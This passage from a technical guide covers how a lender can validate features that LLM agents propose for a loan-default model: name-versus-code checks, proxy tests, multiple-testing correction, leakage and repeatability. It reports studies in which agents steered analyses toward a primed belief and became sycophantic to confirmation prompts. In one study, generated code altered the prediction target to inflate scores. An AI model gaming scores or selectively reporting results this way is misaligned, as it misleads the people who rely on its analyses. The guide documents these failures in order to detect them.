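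A single artificial dataset can't show how well the method would name features in loan records. The letters come from ten templates that state most signals outright, such as "5 years", and the designers kept almost all correlations between signals below 0.2. In loan records, income, age and time in a job rise and fall together, which makes it much harder to tell which one a feature measures.

The study's test on real debates doesn't show whether the features mean what their names say. From 300 exchanges on ChangeMyView, the method found 29 features of the replies, such as "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone", and the filter kept 16 of them with a loss of at most half a point of accuracy. Features related to evidence were more strongly linked to persuasion than features related to tone. But these debates had no planted features to check the names against. "Concrete illustrations"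 may predict persuasion because illustrations persuade, or because GPT-5.4 mini gives any long, careful reply a high score for illustration.

### What a SHAP ranking can show

Suppliers often present a SHAP ranking when asked what a feature means. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. It credits each feature with the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over the different orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk of default on average and 22 percent for one applicant. SHAP might assign 7 of the extra 12 points to "job stability", 3 to debt divided by income and 2 to everything else. The ranking orders features by the average size of their contributions across many applicants.

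Barlier and Skrlj report that their LLM-written attributes dominate this ranking, and they conclude that the attributes give a "fully transparent" audit trail for every prediction. The ranking shows only that the model relies on the attributes. SHAP uses the numbers in a column, not its name. If someone renames "job stability" to "form completeness", the column still gets its 7 points. If GPT-4.1-nano labels half of the family projects as niche hobbies, SHAP will accurately show how far the wrong labels moved each prediction, but not that they are wrong.

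The lender should still start checking names at the top of the ranking, because a misnamed feature with 7 of the 12 points will appear in many refusal letters.

### Ask people to predict, not to approve

Tests on people are slow, so some researchers use LLMs in their place. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 tests of whether an LLM can work out what a prediction model will do from its printed description alone. In one, GPT-4o is given the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01 and has to work out the model's prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. An answer close to 5.97 passes. In other tests, it has to identify which input matters most, or what input would produce a given output.

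The interpretability score is the share of tests passed. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69. TabPFN, a neural network that was the most accurate of the existing methods, scored 0.17. Coding agents then rewrote the prediction models over many rounds to raise both accuracy and this score, and one of the resulting models reached 0.71 while predicting almost as well as TabPFN. The scores come from 157 tests held back from the agents.

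Singh and colleagues designed the score for tools that agents will read, so it would be a poor substitute for testing descriptions on loan officers. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, failed about three in ten questions on linear regression, many of which a patient person with a calculator could answer. But it can also work through a list of 500 coefficients, which no loan officer would finish reading. And when agents tune a description until GPT-4o understands it, the description may suit GPT-4o better than other readers.

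Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested descriptions on both people and LLMs. They trained the model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and collected statements about how its behaviour changed during training. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the statements from summaries of the games. Others came from patterns of activity inside a separate model as it processed the games, and an LLM described these patterns and sorted them into groups.

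Three experts who had built the training environment rated 54 statements without knowing where each came from. They rated Claude's highest, averaging 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness and 0.86 for interpretability. Yan and colleagues then gave 32 volunteers pairs of short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. Without a statement, the volunteers were right 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. One of six LLM-written statements raised this to 89 percent, but the other five lowered it, in one case to zero.

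This is good evidence for a common objection to explainable features, that a fluent explanation makes people confident without making them better informed. Experts on the system rated the statements clear and useful, but those ratings did not predict that most of the statements would mislead the people who relied on them. There were only 277 responses across 18 statements, so the zero may be based on a few answers. The excerpts were also under about 200 words, too short to show a pattern that develops over a whole game.

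LLM judges were not a safe substitute for the volunteers either. Statements from the grouped activity patterns helped a panel of three LLMs in 26 of 29 cases but helped the volunteers in only 7 of 12. A statement about switching to foreign languages raised the LLMs' accuracy by 34 points, but a very similar one lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 28 points.

The objection holds against asking people for their opinion of an explanation, but some explanations worked very well. Volunteers' accuracy rose from 48 to 100 percent when they learned that the model increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area". A reader can look for that in the text, whereas "increasing risk tolerance", which lowered accuracy, requires a judgement about the state of the game. The lender should therefore test whether people can use a description to predict the feature's value, rather than ask reviewers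 whether the description is clear.

### Innocent names for protected characteristics

The correlation test for names can also find a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic such as age, sex or ethnic origin. Suppose the lender's agent proposes a feature called "responsiveness" and describes it as how readily a borrower answers the lender's messages, but the code counts the digital contact channels on file, such as an email address, a mobile number and an app login. The feature improves the default model.

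To test whether the feature's name is accurate, an analyst takes 500 past borrowers and calculates the share of the lender's messages that each one answered. The analyst then correlates the feature with this share and with other things the feature might be measuring. Using the share as a model input would be data leakage, because the messages came after the loan, but the share is suitable for this test.

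| What the feature might measure | Correlation | Share of total squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages answered | 0.15 | 6% |
| Age | −0.58 | 84% |
| Income | 0.20 | 10% |
| Time in current job | −0.05 | 1% |

The "responsiveness" feature reflects a single signal, the applicant's age. Older applicants have fewer digital channels, so the model scores them as worse risks even if they answer every letter. Regulation B doesn't let a scoring system count being 62 or older against an applicant.

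Next, the analyst checks whether the feature still predicts default among borrowers of similar age. If it doesn't, the model was using it as a substitute for age and the lender should drop it. If it does, the feature contains other information, and the lender can look for a column that contains the same information but correlates less with age. The shares in the table are rough because age, income and time in a job also correlate with one another, unlike the signals in the cover letters.

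The lender should also train a model to predict the protected characteristic from all the features in the default model, with and without the agent's additions, and measure how much the additions improve the prediction. Features that look harmless when tested one at a time can predict the characteristic well together. For example, if ten features each have a correlation of 0.25 with age and are uncorrelated with one another, together they explain 10 × 0.25² = 62.5 percent of the variation in age.

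The lender knows its applicants' ages, but Regulation B generally bars it from asking about ethnic origin for an ordinary consumer loan. It would have to estimate ethnic origin, for example from surnames and addresses, and errors in the estimates can make a proxy look weaker than it is.

### What a provenance record should hold

A reviewer can sometimes spot a proxy for a protected group by reading a feature's code, without any data on protected groups. KnowFeat's provenance card for a feature includes the code, the columns it reads, the feature's name and description, and the result of each check. It also lists the rules, risk indicators and expert opinions that the agent cited, and the reasoning that connects them to the design.

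You et al. print one such card for a feature named "high_risk_region_off_hour_ratio", from an artificial dataset of 200,000 digital-currency transactions. The feature is meant to detect money laundering by combining border regions with trading at unusual hours. The code counts only two area codes as border regions, those of Tibet and Xinjiang, and leaves out Yunnan, Inner Mongolia and other places with land borders. Tibet and Xinjiang are the regions most closely associated with China's Tibetan and Uyghur minorities. The "off hours" run for 14 hours, from 6 pm to 8 am, although the expert opinion on the card refers to night-time trading. The feature passed all of KnowFeat's checks, because none of them looks for a proxy or compares the code with the name. A compliance officer could quickly find both problems by reading the code, but not from the name alone.

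The reasoning on a card deserves less trust than the code. The LLM writes the reasoning itself, and it may cite sources for features that it would have proposed without them. In a test by You and colleagues on the same dataset, KnowFeat's detection score (F1, which combines precision and coverage) was 0.973 without its library of rules and opinions and 0.971 with it.

Staff at the Postal Savings Bank of China reported that the cards cut the time to review a feature from 2–3 hours to 15–30 minutes. One of the paper's authors works in the department that gave this feedback. The time saved also doesn't show whether the cards help reviewers find faults, because a reviewer who is too easily convinced by the citations would finish sooner too.

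The lender's record for each feature should include everything on a KnowFeat card, plus some things the card leaves out. For each column the code reads, the record should state when the value becomes available, so that a reviewer can spot leakage. It should identify the model, harness, prompts and data version, and state how many other candidates the agent tried, since one success in 200 attempts is weaker evidence than one in five. It should also include a description written by a person, the results of the tests below, and the name of whoever approved the feature.

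### The test and its pass marks

The lender should run these checks on each feature before adding it to the default model. A feature must pass every check, because a high score on one can't make up for failing another. The pass marks are judgement calls, and the lender should set its own before the agent runs.

| Check | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Code against name | Someone who has not seen the name reads the code and writes down what it computes. A second person compares this with the agent's name and description. | No difference that would change what an applicant does |
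| Independent measure | Correlate the feature with a separate measure of what the name claims, on at least 300 cases. | At least 0.7, and higher than with anything else tested |
| Prediction by people | Ten people read the description. Each then sees the raw records of 20 random pairs of applicants and says which applicant has the higher value. | 80% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Labels (text attributes only) | Two people label 200 cases from the definition alone. | The LLM agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other |
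| Proxies | Correlate the feature with each protected characteristic, then try to predict the characteristic from all the features together. | No correlation above 0.3, and the agent's features raise the AUC for the characteristic by at most 0.01 |

The 0.7 threshold is stricter than the 0.4 used in the cover-letter study. At a correlation of 0.4, the feature and the signal share only 16 percent of their variation, which is enough to show that a method has detected something related to the signal but not enough to justify citing the feature in a refusal letter. At 0.7, they share about half. With 300 cases, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.75. Features that are simple arithmetic, such as debt divided by income, do not need this check because their names give the formula.

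The prediction check tests the description and the name together. People who read that a feature measures job stability will expect the applicant with the longer time in one job to score higher. If the code actually counts completed fields, they will be right about half the time, and the feature fails. Ten people judging 20 pairs each give 200 answers, enough to distinguish 80 percent accuracy from 70 percent.

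The lender also has to test its reviewers by giving some sound features false names and mixing them in with the real proposals. In the earlier calculation, an agent with 50 percent precision needed reviewers who catch about 94 percent of false features. If the reviewers miss one false name in five, they catch only 80 percent, and the lender should not rely on them to catch misnamed features.

A feature that fails because of its name can be renamed and checked again with different people. For example, "responsiveness" could be renamed "number of digital contact channels". It would then pass every check except the one for proxies, because renaming a feature doesn't change whether it is a proxy. Since several of the checks need people, a feature that might appear in a refusal letter should not be added to the default model automatically.

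## Test whether the discovered features are real

A feature can be accurately named but still reflect a relationship that isn't real. "Number of digital contact channels" correctly describes what its column counts, but the column may be related to default only in the loans that the agent searched. Such a relationship can seem real for four reasons. The agent may have tried so many candidates that some looked good by chance, or it may have adjusted a feature until it fitted the validation data. A column may contain information from after the lending decision. Or people may mistake a feature that is only correlated with default for one of its causes.

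### Chance among many candidates

Suppose the agent tries 200 features and 10 are real, meaning they would also help predict default among new borrowers. For each feature, the harness calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature were worthless. It keeps every feature with a p-value below 0.05. The test has 80 percent power, so it detects 80 percent of the real features.

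| | Tried | Pass the test, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Real features | 10 | 8 |
| Worthless features | 190 | 9.5 |
| Total | 200 | 17.5 |

Of the 17.5 features that pass, 9.5 are worthless, or 54 percent. A 5 percent test passes 5 percent of the worthless features, but the share of passing features that are worthless also depends on how many of the features the agent proposes are real. If 100 of the 200 features were real, the same test would pass 80 real ones and 5 worthless ones, so only 6 percent of the passing features would be worthless.

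In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, behavioural data on 100 people and asking it for interesting patterns. Within minutes, the agent had run every pairwise correlation and group comparison and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). A dataset with ten variables has 45 pairs. If none of the pairs were related and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would be that low 58 percent of the time.

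### The Benjamini–Hochberg correction

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false findings among those the agent reports. The lender first chooses the share q that it will tolerate, say 5 percent, and sorts the p-values of all m candidates from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m)·q

and keeps the k features with the smallest p-values. Over many uses, the average share of false findings is at most q. This holds if the tests are independent, and also for some kinds of positive dependence between them.

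Suppose 17 of the agent's 200 features have p-values below 0.05. The table shows some of them, with the limit that each must meet.

| Rank | p-value | Limit if m = 200 | Limit if m = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00025 | 0.0029 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0059 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00075 | 0.0088 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0010 | 0.0118 |
| 5 | 0.0044 | 0.00125 | 0.0147 |
| 17 | 0.0470 | 0.00425 | 0.0500 |

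With the correct count of 200, the lender keeps three features. If the harness has deleted the 183 failures and an analyst corrects for only the remaining 17, all 17 pass. Whenever every p-value on a list is below 0.05, the correction removes nothing, because the largest p-value always meets its limit (here, 17/17 × 0.05).

The log must therefore contain every feature the agent tested, including discarded ones, and every cut-off, subgroup and time window it tried. For attributes extracted from text, it should also contain each version of the labelling prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who changes the prompt's wording, the output format and the model's randomness until one configuration gives a significant result, then reports only that one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that errors from such choices add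 to those from ordinary p-hacking (changing an analysis until the result is significant).

The correction also removes real features. If the ten real features are equally strong, about three will survive on average, compared with eight before the correction. Testing on more data is a better remedy than loosening the limit. With four times as many loans in the test, nearly all ten would survive, along with 0.5 false features on average.

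Correcting the p-values from the agent's own search also doesn't account for how the agent uses earlier results to decide what to try next. The lender should instead test the agent's final candidates on loans the agent has never seen and calculate new p-values. It then needs to correct only for the features it tests on those loans. In the example, an average of 17.5 features would reach this test. If the new set of loans were as large as the first, about five of the ten real features would survive both tests, with very few false ones.

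### Agents that search for a preferred result

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how an agent's starting belief affects its search. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report. Each agent's prompt included a short paragraph favouring one side of the dispute or the other. The researchers asked every agent for a rigorous analysis and did not ask any of them for a particular result.

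The agents tended to report effects that matched their assigned belief. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they used those results to choose further analyses, and again when they picked one to report. For example, two agents saw nearly the same negative effect of immigration in a simple model and responded in different ways, either of which could be reasonable. The anti-immigration agent took the effect as evidence for its belief, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and looked for a model that would remove them.

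Miao and colleagues also ran the immigration question on data in which they had randomly broken the link between immigration and welfare attitudes. Every agent could have reported a model with an effect near zero, but a gap of 0.008 remained between the two sides, down from 0.020 with the link intact, because the agents were finding support for their beliefs in noise.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the 160 reported analyses. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields checked a sample of 40, and the majority verdict was no major error in 78 percent of them. That figure is rough because the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. They saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they could not detect selective reporting. A reviewer at the lender who reads a report on one feature would have the same problem.

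The lender's prompt should therefore not reveal which answer anyone hopes for. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's success at detecting results that don't reproduce fell from 90 to 60 percent when the prompt invited confirmation. This is a second-hand account on a blog, but it fits with what Miao and colleagues found.

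A better model won't necessarily report only real features. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from whether the evidence determines the analyst's conclusion. Ability is also still a problem. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that LLM agents can make subtle errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests. The harness should calculate every p-value with fixed code that a statistician has checked, so that the agent can't choose the test.

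For hypotheses, the choice of analysis often matters more than it does for a computed column. Whether borrowers with high debts default twice as often depends on which loans the analyst includes and what else the model controls for. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to check whether a result comes from an unusual choice. Agents with opposing and neutral beliefs run many analyses of the same data, and an AI reviewer discards those with major errors. Let L be the share of the remaining analyses with a result as low as the reported one or lower, and H the share with a result as high or higher. Then

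m = 2·min(L, H)

One human research team reported a negative effect of immigration more than 12 standard errors from zero. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 3 percent of the 4,392 analyses in the comparison set gave a result that extreme. The set cost about $100. An m-value doesn't prove whether a result is right or wrong, because an unusual analysis may be the best one, and thousands of analyses that agree can share the same leaked column.

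### Overfitting to the validation data

An agent that revises its features after every validation score will gradually fit them to noise in the validation data. Hao and colleagues measured this in June 2026 with LATTEArena, their framework for comparing feature-engineering methods. They rebuilt the methods as 24 configurations and used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, by default. They randomly split each dataset six times into training, validation and test data, in the same 3:1:1 ratio as the lender's loans.

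They report three kinds of accuracy gain. Validation gain is a random forest's improvement on the data the agent uses to choose its features. Test gain is the same prediction model's improvement on data the agent hasn't used. AutoML test gain is the improvement on the test data when the features go into AutoGluon, which automatically trains and combines many kinds of prediction model.

OGR, a configuration in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote a formula in response to its score, had the highest average validation gain in classification. The table compares its gains, in percentage points of accuracy, with those of Autofeat, a conventional tool that doesn't use an LLM.

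| | Validation gain | Test gain | AutoML test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGR, average | 3.55 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| OGR, best result from repeated runs | 5.15 | 2.45 | 1.74 |
| Autofeat, average | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

About four-fifths of OGR's validation gain disappeared on the test data, and its features made AutoGluon slightly worse. A supplier that quoted only the best runs could still advertise an AutoML gain of 1.74 points. Autofeat had a much smaller validation gain than OGR but almost the same test gain, and its average AutoML gain was higher than any LLM configuration's. Of the 22 LLM configurations in the results table, 14 reduced AutoGluon's average accuracy, and the best raised it by only 0.13 points.

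Hao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the validation data and to the model that scores the features. The fall from validation to test gain is good evidence of overfitting. A low AutoML gain is harder to interpret, because a real feature adds nothing if AutoGluon can already extract the same information without it. On a dataset of poker hands, some configurations wrote code that raised the random forest's accuracy from 74 to almost 100 percent. The features clearly captured something real about the hands, but one of these configurations left AutoGluon's accuracy unchanged. The lender should therefore measure the gain in its own default model, not in a simpler model chosen by the supplier.

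Overfitting is worst on small datasets. The smallest in LATTEArena has 294 heart patients, which leaves about 59 for validation, so changing one prediction can move accuracy by 1.7 points. On two datasets with about 112,000 and 424,000 rows, OGR's average gain was 2.40 points on validation data and 2.50 on test data. The lender's 200,000 loans fall within this range, so overfitting may be a smaller risk for it than for a hospital with a few hundred patients. The lender should still count its defaults, because at a 2 percent default rate, 40,000 validation loans include only 800 defaults.

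*Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with DeepSeek-V3. Adding the agents' features to two automated modelling systems on five datasets raised AUC in nine of the ten comparisons. The average gain with one of the systems, H2O AutoML, was 0.011. The choice of data may explain part of the difference. Hao and colleagues chose datasets for their difficulty and excluded some on which LLM methods already scored almost perfectly. Dong and colleagues report this comparison for only 5 of their 23 datasets.

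LATTEArena also reports a "success rate", which is the share of the LLM's outputs that the harness can parse and run without errors. It doesn't measure how many features are real. OGR had one of the two highest success rates, at 99 percent, even though its average AutoML gain was negative. Python code had the lowest success rates of the output formats. Some of the code referred to columns that didn't exist, and some altered the prediction target to inflate the score.

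Hao and colleagues recommend always keeping a separate feature-selection step, because removing it cut the validation gain by 39.5 percent. On small datasets, they advise generating several sets of features and choosing the best, which they found partly reduced overfitting. They also recommend rule-based error correction to prevent crashes. Their advice to use iterative rewriting when the budget is unlimited is less convincing, because simple prompting achieved a higher validation gain than OGR when they gave both the same budget.

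### Data leakage

Testing on held-out loans doesn't expose leaked columns, and many are harder to spot than the count of calls from the collections department. For example, an "employment status" column may look harmless until someone learns that staff update it when they phone borrowers who have missed a payment.

An agent can also create a leak from clean columns. Suppose it proposes the default rate in the applicant's postcode, and its code calculates each postcode's rate from all 200,000 loans. In a postcode with five loans, one-fifth of the value comes from the applicant's own outcome. The feature will do well even on the held-out loans, because it contains their outcomes. To remove the leak, the code must use only outcomes the lender knew on the day of each application. The corrected feature would still need the proxy test, since postcodes can stand in for ethnic origin.

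Dong and colleagues warn that their system may propose leaking features if the column descriptions are ambiguous. They recommend marking the columns most likely to leak and checking for leakage when the code runs. The lender can go further by withholding from the agent any column without a confirmed cut-off date.

### Prediction and causation

Suppose the agent finds that applicants who choose to repay by direct debit default less often. This may only be because careful people are more likely to choose it. The feature can still help the lender rank applicants. But if the lender makes direct debit compulsory, careless borrowers will use it too, so the feature will stop predicting defaults, and the number of defaults may not change.

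Past borrowers chose for themselves whether to pay by direct debit, so the lender would need an experiment to find out whether direct debits reduce defaults. It could require direct debits from a randomly selected half of new borrowers and compare default rates between the two halves. A lower rate in the selected half would be good evidence that direct debits help.

A use is purely predictive only if acting on the prediction doesn't change how the feature relates to the outcome. This is easy to misjudge in medicine. For example, doctors might treat pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively, so that hospital records show them dying less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that forecasts deaths under current care can use this pattern. But if the hospital uses the same model to decide who can go home, it may withdraw the treatment that keeps such patients alive.

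### Agents seldom check their own findings

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents check their findings when nobody gives them the expected answer. It has 40 tasks built from peer-reviewed studies in ten scientific fields. In each task, the agent received the data and a neutral research goal, but not the study's conclusions or method.

Another LLM, GLM-5.1, scored each of the agent's claims on 29 items worth 100 points in total. Evidence that a reader could trace from the data to the claim was worth up to 45 points. Control tests and robustness were worth 15 each, confirmation on independent data and novelty 10 each, and a concrete test that could disprove the claim 5. Checks that the agent suggested but didn't run earned no points. The best claim counted for 60 percent of the task score and the second-best for 20 percent. The rest depended on the number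 of adequately supported claims and any overlap with the original study's findings. The agent lost points for asserting something that its own results contradicted.

Four coding agents did the tasks, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The columns after the total show the share of available points each agent's claims earned.

| Agent | Total out of 100 | Traceable evidence | Control tests | Robustness | Independent data |
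|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.3 | 79% | 16% | 14% | 0.1% |
| OpenScience | 59.0 | 81% | 14% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Codex CLI | 58.8 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 58.4 | 79% | 11% | 9% | 0.0% |

The differences in the total scores are small enough to be due to chance. All four agents could usually show where a claim came from, but they rarely tested whether a simpler explanation would do or whether the same analysis would find a pattern in data with no signal. In one chemistry task, the curves have sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from interpolation between measurements. An agent could check this by trying a different interpolation method. The agents scored between 51 and 60 on this task.

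Yang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is scientific judgment rather than coding. That is plausible, but they tested only one mid-capability model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and ran each agent once per task. They had not yet compared the LLM's scoring with human experts' scoring. The scores for independent data are low partly because some tasks had only one dataset. The total scores measure how well an agent supported its claims, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of the claims were true.

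The low scores show only that the agents didn't run the checks. The code for shuffling a column is trivial, so a lender can build the checks into the harness and run them on every feature instead of waiting for a model with better judgment.

### The checks, in order

| Check | Procedure | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut-off dates | Record when each column's value becomes known. Rebuild each past application as it looked on the day of the decision. | The feature uses nothing from a later date |
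| 2. Sealed held-out set | Lock away 40,000 loans before the agent starts. Test the final list of features on them once. | The gain in the default model survives a Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
| 3. Shuffled outcomes | Randomly reassign the outcomes among the loans and run the whole agent again. | The agent reports no features |
| 4. Later period | Train on older loans and test on the newest ones that have had time to default. | The effect has the same direction and at least half its original size |
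| 5. Another site | Repeat the test at another branch, lender or hospital. | The same as for a later period |
| 6. Causal test | Ask experts for other explanations, then run an experiment if possible. | Changing the feature changes the outcome |

The lender should check cut-off dates first because a leaked column would spoil most of the later results. It should seal the held-out loans in a file before the search begins and open the file only after the agent has passed the shuffled run. Otherwise, a faulty agent would use up the only clean test. The agent must have no access to the file, and whoever holds it should record each date it is opened.

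For the shuffled run, the lender should use the same prompts and number of attempts as in the real run, without telling the agent that the data is shuffled. It must also clear the agent's memory, which might contain features from the real loans. If default rates changed over the years, the lender should shuffle outcomes only among loans from the same month, because shuffling across months would also remove the real change over time.

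Any feature that the agent reports from shuffled data is false. If the real run reports 20 features and shuffled runs report an average of 5, chance could account for about a quarter of the real findings. An agent that presents debt divided by income as a discovery from shuffled loans is repeating prior knowledge about lending. If the postcode default rate appears to predict shuffled outcomes, the code is probably using those outcomes to calculate it. The shuffled run can't detect the problem with the collections calls, because shuffling breaks their link with default. That column predicts default very well in the real run, and only the cut-off dates reliably expose the problem.

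Testing on loans from a later period can show whether a feature still works when the economy or lending rules change. A random held-out set can't show this, because its loans come from the same years as the loans used to find the feature. Neither test covers applicants the lender refused, so a feature that works among approved borrowers may fail if the lender starts approving a different kind of applicant.

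Experts can suggest explanations that the agent missed, such as a change in how staff record employment. Their approval is weak evidence that a feature causes the outcome, because trained reviewers often accepted opposing conclusions in the study by Miao and colleagues. If an experiment would be unethical or too slow, the lender should describe the feature as a predictor and not tell applicants that changing it will lower their risk.

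A lender that uses features only for prediction can skip the causal test. It can also skip the test at another site if it will use the feature only for the kinds of applicants and places the data cover. It needs to run the other four checks before any feature enters the default model. If the agent only suggests features, the lender can start with cut-off dates and a shuffled run, and leave the sealed set and the later period until an analyst wants to adopt a feature.

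## Test whether repeated runs give the same result

An agent may find a feature in one run and miss it in another, even if the feature is accurately named and holds up on new loans. Suppose the lender runs the agent twice with the same data and prompt. Each run finds 15 good features, but only five appear in both. The two loan-default models built from these lists may be equally accurate, but they will refuse different people near the cut-off. Freezing the first list as code wouldn't explain why the lender chose it over the second.

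### Why identical runs differ

An LLM writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible continuation and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model takes the most probable continuation. Many reasoning models don't let users change this setting.

Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to rounding, to the number of other requests the server is handling, and to the order in which its processors do the arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs very slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If two continuations are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which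 one the model produces. *STALE* (2026) adds that different endpoints may run the same model slightly differently.

Short answers usually vary little between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports accuracy between 77.9 and 78.7 percent across six runs of a 1,540-question test with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. An agent's runs can differ more because each step starts from the result of the last one. If the agent tests income first in one run and job history first in another, it gets different scores back, which lead it to try different things next. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports substantial variation between repeated runs in hypothesis testing and charts, mainly on medium and hard tasks.

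Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents succeed. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures only whether the runs agree. The lender can use the same formula for planted features, with p as the share of runs that find a given feature.

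Consistency was low for all 15 models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways available to attempt a task. The tasks did not involve feature discovery, and each benchmark used only one harness, but the findings give the lender no reason to assume that a newer model will give the same result on repeated runs.

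### Sensitivity to wording, layout and examples

Running the agent several times can average out random variation, but it can't correct for sensitivity to the prompt. Ten runs with one prompt may agree with each other but disagree with ten runs with a reworded prompt.

A tester can measure this by comparing lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one of them. For example, the agent from the first section reported twelve findings, which included exact matches for six of the ten planted causes. The two lists together contain 16 different items, so the index is 6/16, or 0.375.

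Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistical results for genes and asked each for a ranked list of 20. One prompt put slightly more emphasis on statistical significance, and the other on effect size. Across the two prompts, GPT-5.2's lists shared about 17 of 20 genes (a Jaccard index of 0.74). Gemini's shared about three (0.08), although its answers to each prompt barely changed over ten runs. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since the prompts did not ask for quite the same thing, but an analyst could easily make an edit like this without expecting it to replace most of the list.

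Rabanser and colleagues found a similar weakness when they reworded instructions without changing the meaning. Most of their agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but the agents differed widely in how much accuracy they lost from the rewording.

The examples in the prompt can also change the result. Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, asked LLMs which variables matter most, whether each one raises or lowers the chance of the outcome, and where the cut-off lies. They used eight datasets, including the German credit applications on which FAMOSE lost accuracy. On that dataset, showing GPT-3.5-Turbo some example borrowers made its ranking of the variables worse and more erratic. On most datasets, the choice of examples affected the answers more than their number did. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations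 old, and the other models in the study were small, so current models may be less sensitive to the examples. The lender should still check which loans its harness shows to the agent, because different loans might lead to different features.

A factorial design can separate these influences by running every combination of the settings under test. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* to test Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. The agents built models of how people behave in a word game, in 144 runs that varied six factors, including reasoning effort and the amount of training data. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting roughly tripled Claude Code's median use of new tokens but did not significantly improve either agent's target score after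 correction for multiple tests.

He and colleagues ran each combination only once, citing the expense, so their results can't show how much two identical runs would differ. Their most expensive run took over 70 minutes and cost more than $33. The lender needs to repeat runs even if this means testing fewer settings. It could test two prompt wordings and two column orders, running each combination five times, for 20 runs in total. If pairs of identical runs have an average Jaccard index of 0.60, an average of 0.58 for pairs with different wordings would mean that the wording hardly matters, while an average of 0.35 would mean that it matters a great deal.

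### 300 runs on a simulated supply chain

*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) reports the test of repeatability most relevant to the lender. Most of the researchers work at deepsense.ai, an AI firm. They simulated a supply chain in which goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to shops and customers. Some producers deliver bad batches of certain goods, but the data doesn't label these batches as bad. The agent has to use falling demand, changed orders and lost sales to work out which combinations of supplier and product caused the problems, and list them. A Jaccard index of 1 means the list is exactly right.

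The study tested 15 configurations, mostly models at both low and high reasoning effort. Each configuration ran five times in each of four conditions, for 300 runs in total, all with the same harness. The table shows the average score in each condition.

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Reference: raw data, short prompt, strong signal | 0.409 |
| Redundant summary tables added | 0.397 |
| Unambiguous prompt | 0.394 |
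| Weaker signal, different simulation setup | 0.225 |

The overall mean was 0.356. GPT-5.4 at its extra-high effort setting ("xhigh") had the highest average, 0.875, followed by GPT-5.2 xhigh with 0.650. GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.373 at low effort, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at low effort (0.460) than at high effort (0.343). An approval should therefore specify the effort setting as well as the model.

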